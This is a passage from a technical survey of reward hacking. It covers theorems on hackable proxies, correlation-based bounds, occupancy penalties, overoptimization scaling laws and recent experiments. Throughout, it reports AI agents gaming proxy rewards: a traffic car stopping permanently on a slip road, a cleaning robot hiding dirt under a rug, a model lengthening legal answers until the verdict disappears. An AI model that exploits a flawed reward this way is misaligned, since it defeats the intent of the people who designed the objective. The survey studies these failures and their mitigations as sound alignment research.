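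John Wentworth raises a more basic objection in a comment on Karwowski and colleagues' blog summary. He argues that Goodhart's law is about proxies that fail to generalise, not proxies that are approximately right. The cobra bounty, for example, is no longer even roughly right once people breed cobras. One of the researchers replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, whereas people usually judge a proxy by the situations they have seen. The angle between two rewards may therefore be wide even if they agree in ordinary use. The theory can cover the cobra case, but only if someone knows that the angle is wide, which records from before the bounty would not show.

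### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is almost impossible to avoid the need for a stopping rule by finding a proxy that is incomplete but safe to raise by any amount. The paper calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

Their main theorem applies to any decision process with finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. It assumes that the set of allowed policies contains an open set, a region in which any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another allowed policy. Under these conditions, if two rewards are unhackable and neither gives all allowed policies the same return, they rank all allowed policies identically.

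If the proxy and the true reward differ in direction at all, some third direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy and more than 90 degrees from the true reward. A small step in that direction from a policy inside the polytope raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Allowing only policies with nearly the highest possible return does not prevent this, because they still form a region where such a step is possible. Allowing only nearly deterministic policies does not prevent it either.

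The result changes if there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot cannot randomise, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. If the robot can randomise, even the first proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic half the time scores higher than always cleaning only the kitchen but is worth half as much to the owner.

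Skalse and colleagues state that, for any finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a return can only rise, fall or stay constant, so any two non-constant rewards rank the policies in either the same order or opposite orders.

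The 2026 paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that have the right reward but a wrong model of their environment. For instance, a marketplace might plan its messages using simulated users who forgive interruptions more readily than real users. In large sets of policies, some pair will almost always rank one way in the simulation and the opposite way in reality. Finite sets protect less against a wrong model than against a wrong reward, because the usual conditions no longer guarantee that a safe, imperfect model exists. The paper derives a planning horizon within which any reversal must be small, but a short horizon makes the marketplace ignore the later effects of its messages, which are the reason to plan ahead.

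Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that unhackability is a very strict standard. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the reversal is tiny or training would never find it. They remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so a policy with a low proxy score and an enormous true value is not a serious concern. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard clearly too restrictive. The next section covers that paper's alternative definition, which starts from correlation under a base policy.

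Wentworth's comment includes a simple argument that fills part of this gap. If the proxy return is within ε of the true return for every policy, maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε of true return, even if the pair is hackable. But in a many-step problem, small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the return. With a discount factor of 0.99, overrating one state's reward by 0.01 inflates the return of a policy that stays there forever by 1.

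*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an extreme case. An agent can earn a large reward M at a goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 at an intermediate state. If M is large enough and the wait long enough, the policy that maximises the proxy stays in the intermediate state and never reaches the goal. For example, if the goal is worth 100 and the agent can reach it once every thousand steps, pursuing it earns an average of 0.1 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step by the proxy, but may earn no true reward. The error is a twentieth of the reward for the goal, but fifty times the average reward per step from pursuing it.

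### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

Many proxies are incomplete because some of what matters is hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when the omitted attributes compete with the measured ones for the same resources. In their example, a content platform's true utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

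Suppose the platform starts with high diversity and well-being, no attribute can fall below zero, and optimisation keeps the two measured attributes equal and the two omitted ones equal. The totals are then:

| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, a small increase in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much, so true utility rises. At the peak, the loss of diversity equals the gain in revenue, and when the measured attributes reach 7, the loss is seven times the gain. True utility therefore turns down gradually, without the sharp bend that a polytope produces.

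Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising a proxy that omits even one attribute eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level. The utility and the resource constraint must both be continuous and rise with every attribute, and the proxy must be continuous and rise with every attribute it includes. For any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the platform example, the floor at zero limits the loss. Returns are also bounded in a finite decision process with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1.

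Skalse and colleagues object that the theorem covers only environments with decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost. These conditions are common where resources are scarce, but omitting an attribute does not cause this harm if the attribute improves along with the measured ones or draws on different resources. The theorem also describes optimisation carried to its limit, whereas the platform would have gained by stopping at 20 if it had been able to recognise that point.

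Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. If the system holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitable proxy is a true gain. Alternatively, people can replace the proxy at regular intervals with one based on the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the proxy is updated. Combining the remedies leads to the best feasible state, at least if utility is concave and the constraint convex. However, the platform would have to hold diversity and well-being constant or judge how much each is currently worth, and it left both out of the proxy because they were hard to measure.

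## Proxies judged by a reference behaviour

Almost no proxy meets Skalse and colleagues' standard, because that standard covers every policy a learner might adopt, including absurd ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under a base policy, the reference behaviour that the designer had in mind. This requirement is based on how people choose proxies in practice. Someone who proposes average speed as a measure of good traffic is thinking of ordinary drivers, among whom higher speeds go with shorter journey times.

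This correlation, r, is between the proxy rewards and the true rewards of state-action pairs, sampled as often as the base policy visits them. A score counts as a proxy if r is positive. The proxy is called hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy.

Whether a proxy is hackable in this sense depends on the base policy. In the previous section's square, where a marketplace sends messages on receptive and busy days, suppose the base policy sends a message on half of all days. Clicks and purchases then correlate at +0.62. Maximising clicks raises additional purchases from 0.5 to 1, so clicks are not hackable, even though purchases peak at 1.25 along the way. If the base policy is instead the one at the bend, which brings 1.25 additional purchases, the correlation is higher, at +0.78, but clicks are hackable because maximising them lowers additional purchases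 to 1.

### One state or several

In a problem with one state, r is the option-level correlation, with each option weighted by how often the base policy uses it. In the example of three options with a fixed bias, the unit-level correlation is 0.95 but r is −1, so the score does not count as a proxy. In the three-answer example, r is +0.88 and the reward is hackable, because the base policy rarely gives the answer that maximises it.

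With several states, differences between the states also enter the correlation, including differences that no action can change. Suppose half of a marketplace's users are regular customers, half are newcomers, and the base policy picks one of two messages at random. These are the clicks and purchases per hundred sends:

| Users | Price message: clicks | Price message: purchases | Surprise message: clicks | Surprise message: purchases |
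|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 20 | 6 | 24 | 5 |
| Newcomers | 5 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

In both groups, the surprise message gets more clicks and fewer purchases. But r is +0.87, because regular customers click more and buy more whichever message they receive. Sending everyone the surprise message raises clicks from 14.5 to 16.5 and lowers purchases from 3.5 to 3. If the marketplace's state description omitted the type of user, r would be −1 for the same users and messages. A high r is therefore reassuring only if much of it comes from differences the learner can affect.

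### A lower bound on the true gain

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true reward. Let g be the gain in average proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. Let G be the gain in true reward, measured in the same way. Then

G ≥ (1/r)·[g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. With both measures scaled to add up to 1, and μ standing for the new policy and μ₀ for the base policy, it is

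χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1, summed over all states and actions.

It is zero if the policies behave identically, and very large if the new policy often does something that the base policy almost never does.

The bound follows from writing the proxy as r times the true reward plus an error, with proxy and true reward both measured in standard deviations. Under the base policy, this error has variance 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Changing the policy can raise the average error, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the rise is at most the error's standard deviation under the base policy times √χ². Subtracting this maximum from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward.

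For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the error can explain at most 0.6 of the rise, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the error can explain up to 1.2, and the bound is −0.25. The true reward may still have risen, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

The factor 1/r seems to promise more from a weak proxy than from a strong one. However, the same inequality prevents g from exceeding √χ², so with χ² = 1 the bound can be at most 0.5 for r = 0.8 and at most 0.21 for r = 0.4. (Laidlaw and colleagues write that the bound decreases with r, but the limit in their own lemma rises with r.)

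Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound:

G ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

The tighter bound subtracts g² because the part of the policy change that raises the proxy most directly cannot also increase the error. In the two examples, this bound is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and −0.24 instead of −0.25. Both bounds change sign at g = √((1 − r²)·χ²), so the tighter one guarantees larger gains, but only where the original already guarantees a gain.

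If a bandit settles on a single option that the base policy chooses a share q of the time, χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose the base policy chooses equally among n options with evenly spaced proxy scores. The bound then guarantees that the top-scoring option beats random choice only if the correlation r exceeds √((n − 2)/(n + 1)), which is 0.71 for five options, 0.85 for ten and 0.985 for a hundred. For any lower correlation, some set of true outcomes with that correlation would make the top-scoring option no better than random choice.

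### Turning the bound into a training objective

Since a learner cannot observe G, Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising the part of the bound that it can estimate:

average proxy reward − λ·√χ², with λ = σ·√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. If the learner finds a policy that scores higher than the base policy on this objective, the true reward must also have risen. If it finds none, it can keep the base policy and lose nothing.

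In the three-answer example, λ would be 0.48 standard deviations. The policy that maximises the objective never gives answer 2. It gives answer 1 about 95% of the time and answer 3 about 5% of the time. Average acceptability is 0.875, compared with 0.743 under the base policy and 0.862 for the best KL-penalty result in the earlier table. The original bound guarantees only 0.834. But the result depends on λ, and therefore on r. If λ were less than about a twelfth of this value, the learner would give answer 3 every time.

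The method also needs a base policy that already takes the good actions sometimes. If the base policy never takes an action in some state, χ² is infinite for any policy that does, so the bound gives no guarantee for that policy. For example, a marketplace cannot use the bound to justify sending a new message until it has sent that message to some users at random.

Even with full coverage and a known r, the bound may never be positive, as Laidlaw and colleagues prove with a family of examples. In such cases, a learner that changes policy only when the bound guarantees an improvement would never improve. In one example, r is 0.5 and the learner's action makes no difference in a third of rounds. In the remaining rounds, one action is better than the other on both the proxy and the true reward, and the base policy picks each half the time. Always taking the better action raises the true reward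 by 0.82 standard deviations, but the bound for this policy is −0.60.

### Why small changes in actions are not enough

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities. In a one-step problem, this amounts to penalising changes in occupancy. Over many steps, however, slightly different actions can lead to very different states.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets insulin doses. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. At each step, a policy trained on the proxy may be only slightly more likely to give a little less insulin, so its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's. But the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Because glucose levels are part of the state, a penalty on occupancy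 grows as they drift.

A small change in a policy's actions can cause a much larger change in the time it spends in each state. Suppose a policy starts in a good state and has a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to a bad one. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends half of its discounted time in the good state. If the chance rises to 2%, the share falls to about a third, although the policy acts differently in only one step out of a hundred. With chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and a discount factor of 0.999, the share again falls from a half to a third, but the KL divergence between the action probabilities is ten times smaller. Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no penalty from a broad family of divergences between action probabilities can guarantee that the true outcome improves, whatever the penalty's scale.

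They prefer chi-squared to KL divergence because it penalises rare behaviour more heavily. In the earlier section on strong selection, the policy that produced one-in-a-billion outputs 1% of the time had a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. But the bound requires the rewards to have finite variance under the base policy, so it doesn't cover the heaviest tails.

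Occupancy is harder to measure than action probabilities, which a policy network outputs directly, so the researchers train a second network, a discriminator, to tell whether a state and action came from the new policy or the base policy. If the discriminator is perfectly trained, its output can be used to calculate the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state and action to how often the base policy does. The training algorithm subtracts an amount proportional to this ratio from the proxy reward.

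### Tests in five environments

Three of the five test environments come from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who built simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control to study how proxies fail. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they varied the agents' capabilities by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward fell abruptly once capability passed a threshold, so tests with weaker agents would have given little warning. The correlation r would have given no warning, because it depends only on the base policy and is therefore the same for weak and strong agents.

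In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars join human drivers where a slip road merges with a motorway. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is based on journey times. A policy trained only on speed stops its car permanently on the slip road. Motorway traffic then moves faster because nobody merges, but the cars stuck behind the stopped one never arrive. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political damage.

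Laidlaw and colleagues added two more tests. In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The other test trains a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against a reward model with 70 million, and a reward model with 8 billion stands in for the true reward. In all five environments, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, and training on it without a penalty ended below the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty of each type:

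| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | – |

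The glucose control results support the theory best. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the action penalty achieved none. In traffic control, the action penalty was nearly as good as the occupancy penalty. In the pandemic simulation, the best occupancy penalty, which used KL divergence, achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. The proxy in that simulation omits political cost, and a penalty can keep a policy from exploiting the omission but cannot train it to reduce that cost.

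For the language model, chi-squared divergence did slightly better than the usual KL penalty, at 16.94 compared with 16.81, and its results varied less. When another language model compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's, the chi-squared versions won 52% to 54% of comparisons in all five runs. The KL versions had a median win rate of 51.5%, but one run won only 12%. The researchers did not train on the 8-billion-parameter reward model for comparison because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too, so it is only a better proxy for the true outcome.

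The scores also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which would be unavailable in a real application. The scores depended heavily on this choice. In traffic, an occupancy penalty at a quarter of its best strength scored −54, almost as bad as no penalty. In glucose control, the strongest chi-squared penalty on states and actions scored −113, well below the base policy's −72.6. In theory, that penalty is strong enough, for any positive r, that maximising the objective exactly could not produce a score below the base policy's. The loss must therefore come from imperfect training or errors in estimating the divergence.

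### Preparing for the worst compatible reward

Liu and colleagues (April 2026) ask what a learner should do if all it knows about the true reward is its correlation with the proxy. They imagine an opponent who, for each policy, picks the worst true reward with that correlation, and they look for the policy that does best against this opponent. The worst case has an exact formula, which is the tighter bound given above, so training can maximise the formula directly without an actual opponent.

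They compared this worst-case method with the original occupancy penalty in the same five environments. These are the average true rewards, from slightly different versions of the environments:

| Environment | Base policy | Original penalty | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
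| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The worst-case method beat the base policy in all five environments, while the original penalty did not beat it in the pandemic simulation. But the original penalty had the higher true reward in three of them. Liu and colleagues emphasise that their worst-case method does better under the worst compatible reward, as expected, since they trained it for that.

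A harder problem is that their own worst-case scores don't guarantee any gain over the base policy. They scale every compatible reward so that the base policy scores zero, so any policy with a guaranteed gain must score above zero. In the four environments for which they report scores at each assumed correlation from 0.1 to 0.9, every policy trained by the worst-case method scored below zero. The best score in traffic was −268. Many of these policies improved the true reward anyway, because that reward was much less unfavourable to them than the worst one with the same correlation.

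The method was also sensitive to the assumed correlation, r. In traffic, it beat the base policy only with an assumed r of 0.3 or 0.4, and in glucose control only with 0.7 or more. Even with a cautious assumed r of 0.1, the true reward in glucose control was −169, about twice as bad as under the base policy. Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case score, which does not require the true reward, and this picked reasonable values. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r when it is unknown.

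One of their suggestions is to measure the true reward for a sample of states and actions from the base policy and calculate a confidence interval for r. With a hundred independent measurements and an estimate of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86, and a cautious developer could use the lower end. Steps from the same episode resemble one another, so a real application would need more than a hundred measurements to get an interval this narrow.

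Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in how the original method estimates occupancy. In traffic, the discriminator's error stayed at about 1.4, the level expected from random guessing. Longer training reduced the error to below 0.2 and made the policies visit unfamiliar states less often. But with a better discriminator, the original penalty led to a lower true reward in the traffic and tomato environments and a higher one in the pandemic simulation. The theory may therefore explain less of the original method's good results in traffic than it seems to.

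Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections and the number of changes in lockdown rules. This assumption rules out many implausible rewards, and in the pandemic simulation it raised the true reward to −9.90. A developer can also use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy neglects. But the method loses some of its advantage if the true reward depends on a feature that was left out.

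### Penalising known exploits

A designer who knows exactly how an agent could cheat can penalise that behaviour directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tests this in a grid of 25 cells with four units of dirt and a bin. A robot can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, and the true reward is the number of units that reach the bin. Before any training, two hand-written policies got almost the same sensor score over 20 random layouts. A policy that always covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 on the true reward, while one that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6.

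An agent trained only on the sensor reached a proxy score of 23 and delivered nothing. Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the agent covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Covering dirt gains only 1 point on the sensor, so it now lowered the agent's total score. The new agent also scored 23 on the proxy, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

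These penalties work because they account for the whole discrepancy between the proxy and the true reward. Every unit that disappears from the sensor's view has gone into the bin, under a rug or into the robot's hands. Over an episode, therefore,

units gone from view = units delivered + units covered + units still carried at the end.

If a designer could stop the agent from covering or keeping more than K units, the number delivered would be at least the number gone from view minus K in every episode. This guarantee would not require a correlation or a base policy. Osei did not test such a hard limit. Osei describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt, but reports three units gone from view and two delivered, so the robot was still carrying one at the end.

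The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Osei gave the second agent 20 episodes of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, and trained it for 800 episodes instead of 500. In an earlier version, the honest examples gradually dropped out of the agent's memory, and its true reward fell back towards the first agent's even though the penalty was still in place. Osei also trained and tested both agents on a single layout.

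Few real proxies have such a short and complete list of exploits. With the honest policy as the base, an occupancy penalty would have ruled out covering dirt even if nobody had anticipated it, because the honest policy never covers dirt. It would also have ruled out any better way of cleaning that the honest policy never tries.

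## Language models trained against imperfect graders

A grader is whatever scores a language model's answers, often a reward model fitted to human preferences and sometimes a formula or a program. Nobody can list every way a written answer could score well without being good, whereas Osei could list every way for a cleaning robot to get dirt out of a sensor's view. Since developers cannot block every exploit in advance, they need to know when further training against a grader stops helping and starts to do harm.

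### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the true outcome throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

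The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and let R be the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n selection: R = d·(α − β·d)
reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d),

where α and β are constants estimated for each proxy. A larger α means a faster gain at first, and a larger β means an earlier fall.

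Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 100 candidates, for example, the gains would be gone at about five million. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

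The best-of-n formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small changes, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from delaying the fall in the gold score. According to the formula, reducing β from α/3 to α/4 roughly doubles the highest gold score.

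More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change it.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not exploit the proxy sooner. Their model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started from better answers, but the true scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the simulations of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, by contrast, more capable agents often ended with a lower true reward. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, however, and thought that more capable systems might one day manipulate a proxy deliberately, which could break the trends they had found.

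The experiments measure how much a small reward model's scores differ from a large one's, but not how much either model differs from human judgement. If both models overrate confident or flattering answers, training can exploit that error while the gold score keeps rising. The fitted curves may therefore understate the harm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap between labels and human intentions as the main limitation of their work.

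### What later work changed

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of answers that people have ranked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. With GPT-4's judgements taken as the true outcome, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence that the true outcome rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one formula.

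Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for such a rule using a larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n selection to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new questions. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached with any number of candidates.

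They also derived a theoretical limit. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of them is relevant to any given question. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit has two parts because a policy can fail to improve for two reasons. A small K keeps it too close to the base policy to use the information in the comparisons, and a small M leaves it without evidence about most of the answers it could choose. A developer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More data helps slowly. If every answer is relevant to every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second part of the limit by only 37%.

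The experiments agreed with the predicted dependence on √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so for this proxy the data support slow growth more clearly than they support the exact formula. The pattern also held when realistic noise reversed about a third of the labels.

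The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. To prove that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons. Maximising such a proxy can never lower the average true reward. That average can fall only if the proxy overrates some answers given the available evidence, as a reward model trained in the usual way may well do.

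### Removing one bias

One remedy for a reward model that overrates long answers is to subtract the effect of length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* how such a correction can pass its test and still fail. They took a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and removes that relationship, and applied it to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

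That correlation was calculated across answers to different questions, but best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same question. Within questions, the correlation was negative for all four leading reward models after the correction, so they now tended to give shorter answers higher scores. For three of them, the new bias was larger than the original one. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores after the correction, and this bias was stronger than before in the four leading models.

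The law of total covariance explains how this is possible. If questions that call for long answers also tend to receive high rewards, the between-question part of the pooled covariance is positive. A correction that brings the total to zero must then leave the within-question part negative, and only that part affects the selection.

The correction had mixed effects on answer quality. In best-of-n selection on AlpacaEval, it lowered the length-adjusted win rate with two reward models and raised it with two others. On GSM8K, it reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points with one model. The correction would have looked successful in all these cases if judged by the pooled correlation.

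Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no statistic from the same test data can solve this problem in general. They construct four cases with identical test data, including the true reward of every answer, and apply the same correction to the same reward model in each. After training, the correction improves the true reward in the first case, improves it but changes another bias in the second, shifts the policy towards another bias without any improvement in the third, and makes the answers worse in the fourth. The cases differ only in the base policy, which matters because the KL-penalised policy depends on how often the base policy gives each answer. Those frequencies cannot be determined from data from another source.

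Their remedy is to train or select separately with the original and the corrected reward, then compare the true outcomes and other biases of the resulting answers. This can distinguish all four cases, but only for biases that someone has thought to measure.

In a training experiment, they subtracted a length penalty from the reward and trained a model with 3 billion parameters by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They ran each strength of penalty four times, with these average results:

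| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the change.

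Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. This is plausible because hedging adds words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and the penalty may also have left the model too little room to work out its answers. The experiment supports the warning about unmeasured side effects better than it supports this mechanism.

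A length penalty might also encourage flattery. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who were at fault in a personal conflict, answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the penalty did not significantly increase flattery in the training experiment. Among 30 published methods for correcting such biases, the researchers found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

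### Legal answers that never reach a verdict

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tracked the correlation between proxy and true reward during training itself. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer legal questions, using GRPO and a proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The proxy took no account of whether the answer was right. These are the results for 320 yes-or-no questions:

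| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answers with a readable verdict | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, if there was a verdict | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model mostly stopped giving a verdict, but it did not clearly get worse at law. When it did give a verdict, it was right at least as often as before, though this rests on only about 35 answers.

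The verdicts probably went missing because the answers were cut off. The instructions asked for the verdict at the end, and the researchers limited every answer to 256 tokens. The proxy kept rewarding additional words beyond that limit, so answers grew until they left no room for the verdict. Sahoo and Shenk also argue that leaving out the verdict is an optimal strategy under this proxy, but they acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate a learned reluctance to commit from truncation. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the matter. The results come from a single training run.

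During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. The correlation between proxy and true reward, calculated over a moving window of 128 answers, stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. With so few answers, chance produces correlations of about 0.09 in either direction, so the final value is not evidence of a negative relationship.

The near-zero correlation correctly suggested that optimising the proxy would not improve the answers, but it did not predict the collapse in accuracy, partly because of how the true reward was defined. A right verdict earned +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, so a model that guesses scores about the same as one that gives no verdict. On the test questions, the untrained model was right 50% of the time and wrong 40%, for an average reward of 0.10. The trained model was right 7.2% of the time and wrong 3.7%, for an average of 0.035. Accuracy therefore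 fell by 43 percentage points, while the average reward fell by only 0.065.

Measuring accuracy directly gave a much earlier signal. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% after 15 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, out of 476 steps. A developer tracking it could have stopped in the first tenth of the run. A rolling correlation is useful only if its measure of the true outcome reflects the failures that matter.

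Sahoo and Shenk suggest adding a reward for correct verdicts, but a small one would not be enough. A bare "Yes" scores about −1.1 on the proxy, while the long answers later in training averaged about 1.0, so the reward would have to exceed 2 for a short correct answer to match that average. Asking for the verdict first and capping the reward for length would be easier.

### Changing weights, selections or prompts

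Developers can raise a model's score by changing its weights through training, or they can leave the weights fixed and either select among its answers or revise its instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three methods. In one of Wahi's production systems, automatically revising a prompt raised a judge model's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had added vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

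Changing a few words of a prompt may seem safer than retraining a model. Wahi tests this idea with an exact calculation over five possible answers and two proxies, without running any language models:

| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
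| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare answers, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Under the base policy, the true reward averages 0.31.

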